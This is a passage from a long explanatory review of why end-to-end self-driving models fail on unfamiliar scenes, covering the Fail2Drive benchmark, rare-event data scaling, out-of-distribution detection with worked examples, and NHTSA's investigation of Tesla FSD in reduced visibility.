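Gerstenecker and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to the four models that drove the familiar routes reliably: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The combined score fell by about 4 per cent when the model only had to ignore something irrelevant, such as roadworks in another lane, and by 7 per cent when it had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. The score fell by 34 per cent when the model had to steer round unfamiliar obstacles, and by 53.6 per cent in scenarios that called for behaviour the models had hardly ever seen, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

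The steering failures show the shortcuts most clearly. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a standard construction site but zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones, even though the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to zero when they removed the sign. PlanT 2.0 also swerved round a mailbox on the centre line, although it was not in the way, probably because a small object there resembles a cone. These models had learned to change lanes in response to certain objects. The way the new obstacles were drawn is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, because many came from the same collection of digital objects as the old ones.

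The same pattern appeared with animals, but it was weaker. Detectors trained on pedestrians responded correctly more often to deer and zebras, which have long upright legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

The models did worst when a wall blocked the road. The wall showed a full-size photograph of a road in four of the five cases and brick in the fifth. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. SimLingo steered along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. But a score of zero means that the models also failed at the brick wall, so the photograph cannot be the whole explanation. TransFuser++ drove on even though it has lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it, so a lack of depth information cannot be the whole explanation either.

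On roads blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, TransFuser++ lost 27 per cent, the smallest loss of the four. In one failure, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. The standard training scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the model had no expert demonstrations of stopping and waiting at a blocked road, and it followed the lane instead.

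The 53.6 per cent loss reflects harder driving tasks as well as novelty, because the "familiar" routes matched with the walls, the blocked roads and the pedestrians walking in the lane have no obstacle at all. The pairs in which one obstacle replaces another isolate the effect of novelty better, and their losses are smaller but still large.

The planner in the last row of the table follows hand-written rules and has perfect information about the scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended it to handle the new scenarios, mainly to check that each one was solvable. Its score shows that a car could have driven these routes, but not whether rules generalise better than networks. To find that out, one would have to test the planner as it was before this extension.

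### Which changes hurt most

Fail2Drive mostly changes objects and behaviour, whereas Mallak and Maalouf changed the surroundings. Besides the large losses on city streets and at night, they found that losses between seasons varied widely. A model trained in summer lost about 10 per cent of its success in autumn and 15 per cent in spring. A model trained in autumn lost 85 per cent in spring, though the autumn-trained model they describe had learned from a single recorded drive. Changing season and time of day together could greatly increase the loss. Moving from a spring day to a summer night reduced success by 81 per cent, far more than the average change from day to night alone.

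The content of the training data mattered about as much as the amount. A model trained on snowy winter scenes succeeded 98 per cent of the time after one change of conditions, against 65 per cent for a model trained on summer scenes. Some of that advantage may come from the tests, because changing one condition from winter produces different scenes than changing one from summer. After two changes, both models succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. In another comparison, adding night-time country roads to the training set raised success on daytime city streets from 61 to 70 per cent and lowered it on the original road by less than two percentage points.

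The largest gains still came from ready-made image features learned from general collections, but these can be slow. The best set, from a model called BLIP-2, took 2.4 seconds to process a frame, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres. The other two sets came within five points of BLIP-2's average success rate and were at least 30 times faster.

### Whether language helps

BLIP-2 learned from pictures paired with text, and several recent driving models go further by writing a sentence about the scene before they choose a path. Researchers hope that a model trained on text about wild animals and roadblocks will handle them better than one that has only copied drivers. Fail2Drive gives this little support. SimLingo, which works this way, had one of the largest drops in performance. It collided in 87 per cent of cases when it was behind a group of pedestrians walking in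 the road, and its commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there, apparently because its training sentences had described it following cars and cyclists.

Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, tested the effect directly by running SimLingo with and without its sentences on 220 simulated routes. The sentences improved driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, worsened it on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest. The group then trained a small add-on network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write anything. The add-on allowed sentences on only about a fifth of frames, and success on these routes rose from 67 to 76 per cent.

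On Fail2Drive's changed routes, the same add-on raised SimLingo's success rate from 55 to 59 per cent. Success on the familiar routes rose too, so the relative loss between familiar and changed routes fell only from 30.6 to 29.8 per cent. Writing fewer sentences improved the model's driving overall but barely improved its handling of unfamiliar situations.

Language models still have some use here. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, features from image-and-text training did slightly better than features from images alone. The benefit seems to come from what a network learned about the visual world beforehand. There is much less evidence that generating text while driving adds to it.

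### Newer systems

The strongest models have improved quickly since the first Fail2Drive results. Ling and colleagues list BridgeDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, at 95 per cent on the familiar routes and 75 per cent on the changed ones. It beats all seven original models on both sets of routes, but its score still drops by 21 per cent in relative terms, close to the original average. BevAD, a camera-only model that generates no text, lost 18 per cent.

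*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervising program to existing driving models without changing them. A small vision-language model proposes a task, such as passing an obstacle. A hand-built skill then calculates the clearance from the measured positions of objects and the free road, using the same method for any type of obstacle. The driving model may continue to steer while the skill sets the speed. With this program, BridgeDrive's success rate rose from 85 to 96.5 per cent, averaged over familiar and changed routes.

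The team had revised that version after studying runs on Fail2Drive, so the benchmark no longer tested it on unfamiliar situations. An earlier version, frozen before any such revision, gives a fairer measure of performance in new scenarios. By the same average, it raised SimLingo's success rate from 67 to 80 per cent and that of another model, AutoMoT, from 64 to 82. The later revisions brought them to 92 and 89. Roughly half of SimLingo's gain therefore came from skills that transferred to new scenarios, and the rest came after the developers had seen the test. SimLingo also gained lidar, because the supervising program uses it.

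Huang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or replaced, on 62 routes from another benchmark. The complete system succeeded on 60 routes, AutoMoT alone on 39, and the system with a rule-based planner in AutoMoT's place on 27. When simple decision trees chose the task instead of the vision-language model, successes fell to 50, so a language model did help when its job was to pick the manoeuvre. These results suggest that combining learned driving with explicit geometry works better than using either alone.

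Long routes are still difficult. SimLingo's driving score is about 85 on short routes and 22 on Longest6, a benchmark of longer ones. The supervising program raises the Longest6 score to 47. Compounding errors may partly explain the lower scores on long routes, but infractions also add up over a longer route even if no mistake leads to another. The scores alone don't show how much each effect contributes.

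### Adapting while driving

A model could also adjust itself on the road when conditions change, which researchers call test-time adaptation. The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, whose results for a move from Boston to Singapore appeared earlier, uses two signals that need no labels. One is the model's uncertainty about what it sees. If it gives probability $q$ to an object being present, the uncertainty is

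$$-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as the model becomes sure either way. The other is the distance between where the model planned to be by now and where the car actually is. At each step the method changes a very small part of the network, about 30,000 of 132 million numbers in one model, and it undoes the change unless the altered network would have predicted the car's present position better.

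Adding severe noise to the camera images of recorded drives raised the share of planned paths that hit something from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent for a model called UniAD. Adaptation lowered the share to 0.72 per cent, recovering about a third of the loss in performance. Across six models, the average recovery was 30 per cent for noise, 23 per cent for artificial fog and 20 per cent for snow.

These are modest gains on a fairly easy kind of shift. Noise and fog affect every frame, so the method has many frames in which to adjust, whereas a wall with a road printed on it appears once. A model that mistakes the picture for a road may already be quite certain, and lowering its uncertainty further would only reinforce the mistake. The position check is also less informative when the model is driving. In a recording, the car's position reflects what a competent human driver did. In a car that drives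 itself, the position mostly reflects the model's own plan, so the two can agree perfectly even as the car heads into the wall. There is much less evidence from tests in which the adapted model was driving than from recordings.

### From the simulator to the street

All the losses above come from simulators or recordings, and nobody has published a comparable paired test of a commercial fleet. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their numbers transfer to real roads, but they do argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness outside it. That seems too strong, because a model trained on real video could fail in CARLA merely because the graphics differ from its training video, and still drive well in Phoenix.

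Commercial systems should probably do better than the research models, which learned from a limited set of staged scenarios where an obstacle on the road nearly always came with the same few props. A company with millions of miles of recordings has examples of roadworks with and without cones. Waymo also checks each planned path against physical limits before the car follows it, which should rule out a path through a wall if the lidar data reaches the check in usable form. Zeng and Dong write that better-looking simulation and better scores on recordings don't necessarily make a car safer on the road, so the newest benchmark results are also uncertain evidence.

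The mechanisms, however, do not depend on the simulator's graphics. Any system that learns by copying drivers can learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanied an action, and it will lack examples of behaviour that its drivers never had to show. The towed pickup in Phoenix looks like a case from a commercial fleet, since Waymo's software predicted that a vehicle would travel roughly the way it was pointing. The simulator results are therefore more useful for identifying which failures to look for than for predicting how often they will happen. A company could settle much of the question by running paired tests on its own software, on a closed track or in a simulator built from its own recordings, and publishing the differences in performance.

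Even a gap measured on the real software would have to be weighted by how often the situation arises. Suppose a changed scene like those in Fail2Drive appears on one trip in 100,000 and raises the car's failure rate on that trip by 20 percentage points. That adds one failure per 500,000 trips. A fleet making a million trips a month would average two such failures a month, but a tester who rode along for a year would almost certainly never see one.

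## Rare events and whether more data can cover them

Many driving situations are as rare as that. Koopman lists Halloween crowds, road closures for foot races, and the chairs that people in some cities put out to reserve a parking space. Each kind of event in this long tail makes up a tiny share of all driving, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps encountering one or another.

The long tail of rare events is a separate problem from distribution shift, since a car can handle rare events badly even on the roads where its training data came from. Suppose one training scene in a million shows a mattress on the road. A model that always gets the mattress wrong has an average error only 0.0001 percentage points higher than one that always gets it right, so training does little to correct the mistake. If the network trains on batches of 512 scenes, a mattress appears in about one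 batch in 2,000.

### The argument for more miles

Many developers have expected more driving to solve the problem. They assume that a large enough fleet will sooner or later encounter nearly every kind of event that matters, that the company can find those events in its recordings, and that training on them will improve the software at a predictable rate, both in those events and in similar ones. They also assume that simulation can supply what the fleet has missed, and that whatever remains will be so rare that the car is safe enough anyway.

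Tesla's fleet is the usual evidence for the first two premises. Tesla's customers had recorded roughly a billion miles by 2019, enough for a hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles to appear about ten times. To find such events, Tesla proposed a "shadow mode", which compares the software's choices with the human driver's and flags disagreements. Liu and Feng mention the idea in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) but note that the literature gives no details of it.

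Supporters cite scaling laws as evidence for the predictable rate, since the errors of language models fall in a regular way as data and computing power grow. They can also cite Waymo as evidence for simulation, because its generative model has simulated a tornado, a raging fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

The last premise is that no company will catch every rare event. Koopman agrees that catching them all was never the right standard, and asks whether developers can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly the risk falls as cars drive more miles.

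### A hundred hazards or a hundred thousand

Suppose the roads of one country contain 100 kinds of hazard that a car's software can't handle, and a car meets each kind once per million miles on average. Another country has 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each once per billion miles on average. Cars in both countries average one dangerous surprise per 10,000 miles, so their early records look the same.

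In both countries the company fixes every hazard the first time a car meets it. If a car meets hazard $i$ at an average rate of $\lambda_i$ per mile, the chance that the fleet still hasn't met it after $M$ miles is $e^{-\lambda_i M}$. The expected rate of surprises is then

$$S(M) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i M}.$$

The table gives the average distance between surprises.

| Miles driven so far | 100 hazards, each once per million miles | 100,000 hazards, each once per billion miles |
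|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 1 million | 27,000 miles | 10,010 miles |
| 10 million | 220 million miles | 10,100 miles |
| 200 million | Practically no hazards left | 12,200 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically no hazards left | 27,000 miles |

After 10 million miles, the first company has almost certainly fixed all 100 of its hazards. The second has fixed about 995, but 99 per cent of its hazards remain, so its cars are hardly any safer. Even after 200 million miles, about the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by August, 82 per cent would remain.

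Koopman (2018) presented a version of this comparison at a NASA workshop, using rarer hazards and a billion test miles. Fixing everything seen in testing improved the second system from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy-tailed distribution could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective.

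Real roads presumably contain hazards of every frequency. Suppose there are four groups: 100 hazards that each occur once per million miles, 1,000 once per ten million, 10,000 once per hundred million and 100,000 once per billion. Each group adds one surprise per 10,000 miles, four in total. Driving ten million miles and fixing the hazards encountered reduces the total to 2.3. A hundred million miles reduces it to 1.3, and a billion to 0.4. Each tenfold increase in driving removes about one surprise per 10,000 miles. If there are still rarer groups, more surprises will remain, and new kinds of vehicle and new local customs keep adding hazards.

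The calculation assumes that each repair removes only one hazard, which supporters of the data argument would reject. A network that learns to avoid one raised trailer may also learn to avoid shelves and the tails of parked jets. If every repair in the second country also removed 99 related hazards, its 100,000 hazards would behave like 1,000 groups, each met once per ten million miles. After 10 million miles, only 37 per cent would remain, and the distance between surprises would be 27,000 miles instead of 10,100. That distance therefore depends as much on how well the software generalises as on the fleet's mileage, and Fail2Drive's results suggest that models trained by copying often generalise poorly.

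### Estimating what the fleet has not met

A company can estimate from its own logs how much of the tail is still missing. Suppose it has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 400 of them are the only example of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind:

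$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{400}{10{,}000} = 4\%.$$

Here $N$ is the number of events and $N_1$ is the number whose kind appears once. To see why this works, we can compare each event in the log with the other 9,999. For 400 of the 10,000 events, none of the others is of the same kind. The next event comes from the same roads, so it should be new about as often. If a fleet logs 1,000 unusual events a week, about 40 should be of a kind it has never recorded.

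The same count distinguishes the two imaginary countries. If both companies keep logging hazards they have already fixed, each has about 1,000 events after 10 million miles. In the second country, about 990 of those events are the only one of their kind, compared with almost none in the first. The second company could therefore discover that its hazards have a heavy tail long before driving a billion miles.

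The estimate depends on how people sort the events. If an engineer files deer, zebras and pigs under "animal", fewer kinds appear only once and the estimate falls, although the software may still react differently to each. The estimate also covers only events that someone or something flagged as unusual, and a car that passes a hazard without registering any uncertainty may log nothing. It applies only to the roads where the log was made, so it isn't valid for another city. It measures how often new kinds of event will appear, but not how dangerous they will be.

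### Why one recording may teach little

The network may learn little from a rare event even after a fleet has recorded it. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity". Each training step applies the average correction over a set of examples. Let $Y$ be the correction to one of the network's internal numbers calculated from one example, $\mu$ the average correction over all examples, and $\rho$ the share of examples that are safety-critical.

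Liu and Feng assume that the corrections from ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that they are typically as large as the corrections from critical ones. An engineer who replaces all the ordinary corrections with zero then still gets $\mu$ on average, but with much less noise. The variances per example are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{critical}} = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2,$$

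and it follows that $\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \sigma^2_{\text{critical}}/\rho$. If one example in a million is critical, training on everything needs at least a million times as many recordings to estimate the correction equally precisely. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but only because they measure rarity in powers of ten. In ordinary terms, making an event ten times rarer makes the variance roughly ten times larger.

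The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to train on the critical recordings, but identifying them is hard. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses. Much of the recording before a crash may also show nothing dangerous. Standard methods for giving rare classes more weight usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, whereas critical driving events can be rarer than one in a million. The problem also gets worse as the software improves, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

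Liu and Feng argue that rarity itself is the problem and that the shape of the tail is not essential. Koopman's objection, which does depend on the shape, seems more serious. In the country with 100 hazards, the fleet soon has about ten recordings of each, and once engineers have identified them, they can repeat them in training as often as they like. In the country with 100,000 hazards, the company has no recordings of 99 per cent of them, so engineers have no examples of those hazards to repeat.

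Liu and Feng also overestimated how much rare events would hold the industry back. They wrote in 2024 that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available, largely because of the gap in safety. But Waymo operates driverless cars within a limited area without having covered all the rare events.

### What the scaling studies measured

The premise about predictable improvement is easier to test, because researchers can train the same kind of model on increasing amounts of data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA did this in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), using between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings from more than ten countries. Their network used camera images to produce a path for the next three seconds. They measured the distance between the end of that path and where the human driver was after those three seconds.

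The error kept falling, but more and more slowly. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced it by 2.6 per cent. Reducing it by a further 1 per cent would take an estimated 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. The last figure is so large because the fitted curve levels off only about 7 per cent below the error already reached. That limit depends on the size of the network as well as the data, since a larger image network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours.

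These gains did not carry over to closed-loop driving. Naumann and colleagues tested the models in a realistic simulator on two stretches of motorway with little traffic and measured how far each model drove before leaving the road. The distance rose until the training set reached 256 hours and then stayed at around one kilometre, even though the largest set was 32 times that size. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images helped. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the way errors compound when a model learns by imitation.

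Waymo's researchers found the opposite. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers and trained models of up to 118 million parameters. As computing power $C$ grew, with model and data growing alongside it, the training error followed

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing power would not remove. In closed-loop simulations lasting 30 seconds each, the number of failures also fell roughly as a power of computing power.

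The study counted a scenario as failed if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The result therefore shows that larger models drove more like Waymo's staff in scenes chosen for interest and variety, but not how much collisions fell. Rather than camera images, the models received a prepared description of the scene that included the position, size and speed of each road user, so the study has little bearing on objects that the perception software misses or misdescribes.

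Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little connection between the two kinds of test because those studies compared models of different designs. That doesn't explain NVIDIA's result, because Naumann and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping the design fixed. The difference in inputs may explain more, because an NVIDIA model that drifted in its lane also had to interpret simulated images from an unfamiliar position. Newer work has not settled the matter. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts an open-source driver-assistance model to a realistic simulator, reports that scores on recordings only weakly reflect closed-loop ability and that longer training brought no clear gain.

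Neither scaling study measured rare events separately, and average performance can improve without any improvement on rare events. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern inside the networks in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained models on up to about 90,000 scenes, and the copying model's closed-loop results levelled off after about 20,000. They then used a simple classifier to read from each network's internal numbers where it predicted nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later.

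With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles that did not matter, but in near-collisions they still picked up the dangerous vehicle too late. Removing other vehicles from the scene should have made driving easier, but the models drove worse, which suggests that they had been using the other traffic as a shortcut. Correcting a wrong prediction inside the network moved its planned path towards a safer one, so the planning part could often have coped with a correct prediction. This is fairly direct evidence that adding data from ordinary driving mostly improves performance in ordinary conditions.

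### Manufacturing the missing examples

If recordings of ordinary traffic add little, engineers can try to add rare events on purpose. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from real videos of such events, some from dashboard cameras. Driving models often need several camera views, but a dashboard camera records only the road ahead, so the program works out how the car moved and generates the missing side views.

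Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, scored 0.534 in closed-loop simulations of 53 rare events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles. Further training on 10,000 randomly chosen clips raised the score to 0.716. Adding rare events with generated views to the training data raised it to 0.748, and using real views of those events instead raised it to 0.764, so the generated views were nearly as useful as real ones. But the random clips alone produced about 85 per cent of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748, so much of the original failure probably had little to do with rarity.

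The collision rate fell from 59 per cent to 11 per cent with the random clips and to zero with the rare events. These percentages look like fractions of 17 or 18 cases, so the difference between 11 per cent and zero would be two collisions. Adding more rare events from Waymo's public data helped with cyclists and unusual vehicles but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of intersections with traffic cones or people directing traffic in the Waymo data, and conclude that how well the data match the target situations matters more than quantity.

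*DriveZero* (2026) also reports gains from simulated data. Adding artificial out-of-distribution scenes raised its model's score to 95.3 on a standard NAVSIM test, where the human drivers' own paths score 94.8. The model also did best with the enlarged training set in a closed-loop simulator that it had not trained on.

World models generate the future of a scene as video. Nearly all driving recordings end safely, so a model trained on them learns to generate safe outcomes even for dangerous moments. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on 100 real accidents filmed from the car involved. Starting half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9 and 12 per cent of cases respectively. In other cases, a crossing van vanished or the car ahead sped away. A new model trained on a mixture of routine driving and accident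 videos generated the collision in 86 per cent of cases.

The new model also generated collisions in 8 per cent of harmless clips from the same collection of videos, and in no more than 1 per cent of clips from a standard driving data set. If a car used the model to monitor every moment, and one moment in 10,000 preceded a crash, even a 1 per cent rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. The model did better at choosing between two proposed paths. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, it chose to brake at every tested moment after the dummy began to cross, while Vista did so at 30 per cent of those moments.

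### Hazards that nobody has imagined

All of these methods begin with an event that somebody has filmed or thought of. Someone at Waymo had to think of a tornado before the company could simulate one. An automated search may find combinations that no engineer listed by varying the positions and timing of ordinary objects until the simulated car crashes. But it can only combine what the simulator contains, so if the simulator has no hand-held stop signs, the search can't produce a road worker turning one round.

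Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving is limited to that company's experience, whereas Waymo's can show an elephant on the road even though no Waymo car has encountered one. This argument is reasonable, because the videos may well include hazards that nobody at Waymo has imagined.

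To get such a hazard out of the model in a useful form, someone still has to request it or recognise it among random outputs, check that it behaves realistically, and decide what the car should have done. *M4World* (2026) describes a driving world model that did not reliably produce rare objects after general training, even when its developers asked for them. They had to train it further on clips of each rare object, and often had fewer than five clips per object. Zeng and Dong consider both the coverage and the realism of generated rare events uncertain.

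A more ambitious version of the reply puts the general knowledge into the driving software. Liu and Feng observe that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, presumably because they already understand much about the world, and suggest that models trained on internet text and images could similarly make up for scarce driving data. The large gains that Mallak and Maalouf got from general image features support this. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that existing vision-language models, without further training, did poorly on dashcam videos of rare events and mostly answered "Normal Driving".

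General training therefore probably reduces the number of rare examples a driving system needs, but there is little evidence that it can replace them. Liu and Feng's remaining suggestion, which depends less on what the software has learned, is to reduce the number of dangerous situations a car gets into, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Formal rules could do this by making the car drive defensively, and roadside sensors could do it by detecting what the car's own sensors cannot. Liu and Feng caution that the extra sensor data can also slow the system down and make its decisions worse.

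## Whether a system can tell that it is out of its depth

A company can't collect every rare event in advance, but its cars can limit the harm by detecting unfamiliar scenes and responding cautiously. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers compute this score in four main ways, all of which depend on something fitted to familiar data.

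### Four ways to score an input

The way to detect an unfamiliar object that takes the least extra computation is to reuse the classifier's output. In the earlier example, the unlisted object's largest share was about 41 per cent, for vehicle. A monitor that flags any object whose largest share is below 60 per cent would flag this one.

But the shares only compare the listed classes with each other. They don't measure whether the object resembles any of them. Suppose a similar object in harsher light activates the same features ten times as strongly, so that the raw scores rise from 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and 1.0 to 20, 18, 5 and 10. The share for vehicle becomes

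$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}+e^{-15}+e^{-10}} \approx 88\%.$$

The monitor now raises no alarm, although the object is no more like a vehicle than before.

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The training data pushes their outputs together on familiar scenes but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a sign of novelty. Suppose $M$ networks each estimate the probability that the lane ahead is clear. If network $m$ gives $p_m$ and the average is $\bar p$, a common measure of disagreement is

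$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If ten networks all give 50 per cent, the result is 0, because the scene is equally ambiguous to all of them. If five give 95 per cent and five give 5 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the result is 0.71 out of a possible 1.

Networks trained on the same recordings tend to learn the same shortcuts, so they can all make the same mistake. In Fail2Drive, four driving models of different designs all failed when a wall blocked the road, so comparing their outputs might not have revealed the problem. Five networks also need about five times the computing power of one, and computing power in a car is limited.

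Engineers can also measure how far a scene lies from the training data. Before its last step, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features $z$. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in training:

$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

The covariance accounts for features that usually rise and fall together. Suppose the brightness of the brake lights ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing have a correlation of 0.9, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. A scene with both at +2 has a distance of about 2. A braking car with broken lights might have a brightness of −2 and a closing speed of +2, which gives a distance of about 9. The monitor would therefore flag this scene, where a network that had learned to brake when it saw brake lights would fail.

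This works only if the network computes both features. A network that never learned to measure closing speed would treat the scene as an ordinary car with its brake lights off. Similarly, a photograph of a road on a wall tends to produce the same features as a real road. The opposite error also occurs, since a strangely painted bus can be very different from anything in the training data yet need no special treatment.

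The newest method is to show the scene to a vision-language model and ask whether anything in it is odd. The model might recognise that traffic lights on the back of a lorry do not control a junction, even though each object is familiar. It might also miss the problem, as the existing models in the VLM-AutoDrive tests mostly did, or describe vehicles that are not there, as SimLingo did. Such models can also be slow, and a slow model can help with a burning vehicle visible from far away but not with something that appears forty metres ahead.

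### A guarantee for familiar scenes

Conformal prediction turns scores like these into outputs with a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. The program outputs a set of possible diagnoses, such as "B or D". At a 95 per cent confidence level, this set includes the right diagnosis at least 95 per cent of the time. A driving system could similarly output "vehicle or bicycle" instead of choosing one.

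To set an alarm threshold this way, engineers could hold back 9,999 familiar scenes from training and score each for strangeness. The car would raise an alarm whenever a new scene ranked among the 100 strangest of the 10,000 scenes, itself included. If the new scene comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent.

The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that the new scene and the held-back ones were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95.4 per cent of clear scenes and 55 per cent of foggy ones. In the first city, where 1 per cent of scenes are foggy, the average is the promised 95 per cent. In the city where 30 per cent are foggy, it is 83 per cent. The guarantee applies only to the average over all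 scenes, so even in the first city it doesn't ensure 95 per cent coverage in fog. It also limits how often familiar scenes set off the alarm but doesn't ensure that unfamiliar ones will. Bellotti and Zhao advise developers to test the coverage in practice as well.

### Odd pictures and hard situations

A monitor that scores only how unusual an image looks would raise an alarm for a zebra on a suburban street, even though the right response is to brake, as for any animal or person. It might raise no alarm for an ordinary van blocking the road, yet in Fail2Drive, models that had never seen an expert stop and wait failed in that situation.

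A system can detect a situation that its planner cannot handle only by checking what the planner does. One check tests whether the proposed path runs through space that the sensors show as occupied, which would catch a plan to drive into the van. Another compares each forecast with what happens next. If the software predicts that a pickup will move forward, and a second later it is two metres behind its predicted position, the forecast was wrong, whatever the reason. This check might have helped with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

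Uber's software in Tempe produced a similar signal when it kept changing the pedestrian's label. A rule to slow down in such cases could have reduced the car's speed early, without training the software to recognize a person pushing a bicycle. But such checks need time to work, and they miss objects the software never detects.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million scenes, 100 are unfamiliar and 95 of them set off the alarm. Of the 999,900 familiar scenes, 9,999 set it off as well. The share of alarms that are correct is

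$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or about one in a hundred.

If the car scores one scene a second, it produces 36 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm about every three hours. Drivers would stop responding to the alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row removes some of the false ones, but a strange billboard stays in view for several seconds and sets off several in a row.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar scenes. If the strangeness scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of the same width, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct. The detector would then flag only 54 per cent of the unfamiliar scenes.

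The response to an alarm can also be milder. With 105 false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile if its benefit in an unfamiliar scene is more than 105 times the harm it does in a familiar one. Briefly lifting off the accelerator may meet that condition, but braking hard on a motorway almost certainly does not.

False alarms are much less of a problem when detecting poor visibility. If visibility is poor in 2 per cent of scenes, 66 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. Fog and glare also affect whole stretches of road, so the software has many frames in which to detect them. Detecting that a car's cameras are dazzled should therefore be far easier than detecting an arbitrary new object.

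### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating how well Tesla's FSD does this easier task. On 17 October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them, in November 2023, killed a pedestrian, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, Arizona, according to KQED. The agency soon asked Tesla to describe every visual or audio warning drivers receive in such conditions, according to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*.

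On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024, the suspected defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026, the description had changed to a failure of the degradation detection system to detect that the cameras' view had become too poor and warn the driver. Under the newer description, FSD could avoid the alleged defect by giving good warnings, even if its driving in fog did not improve.

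In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses included additional crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was late or missing. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla first developed its degradation detection in 2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. It reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

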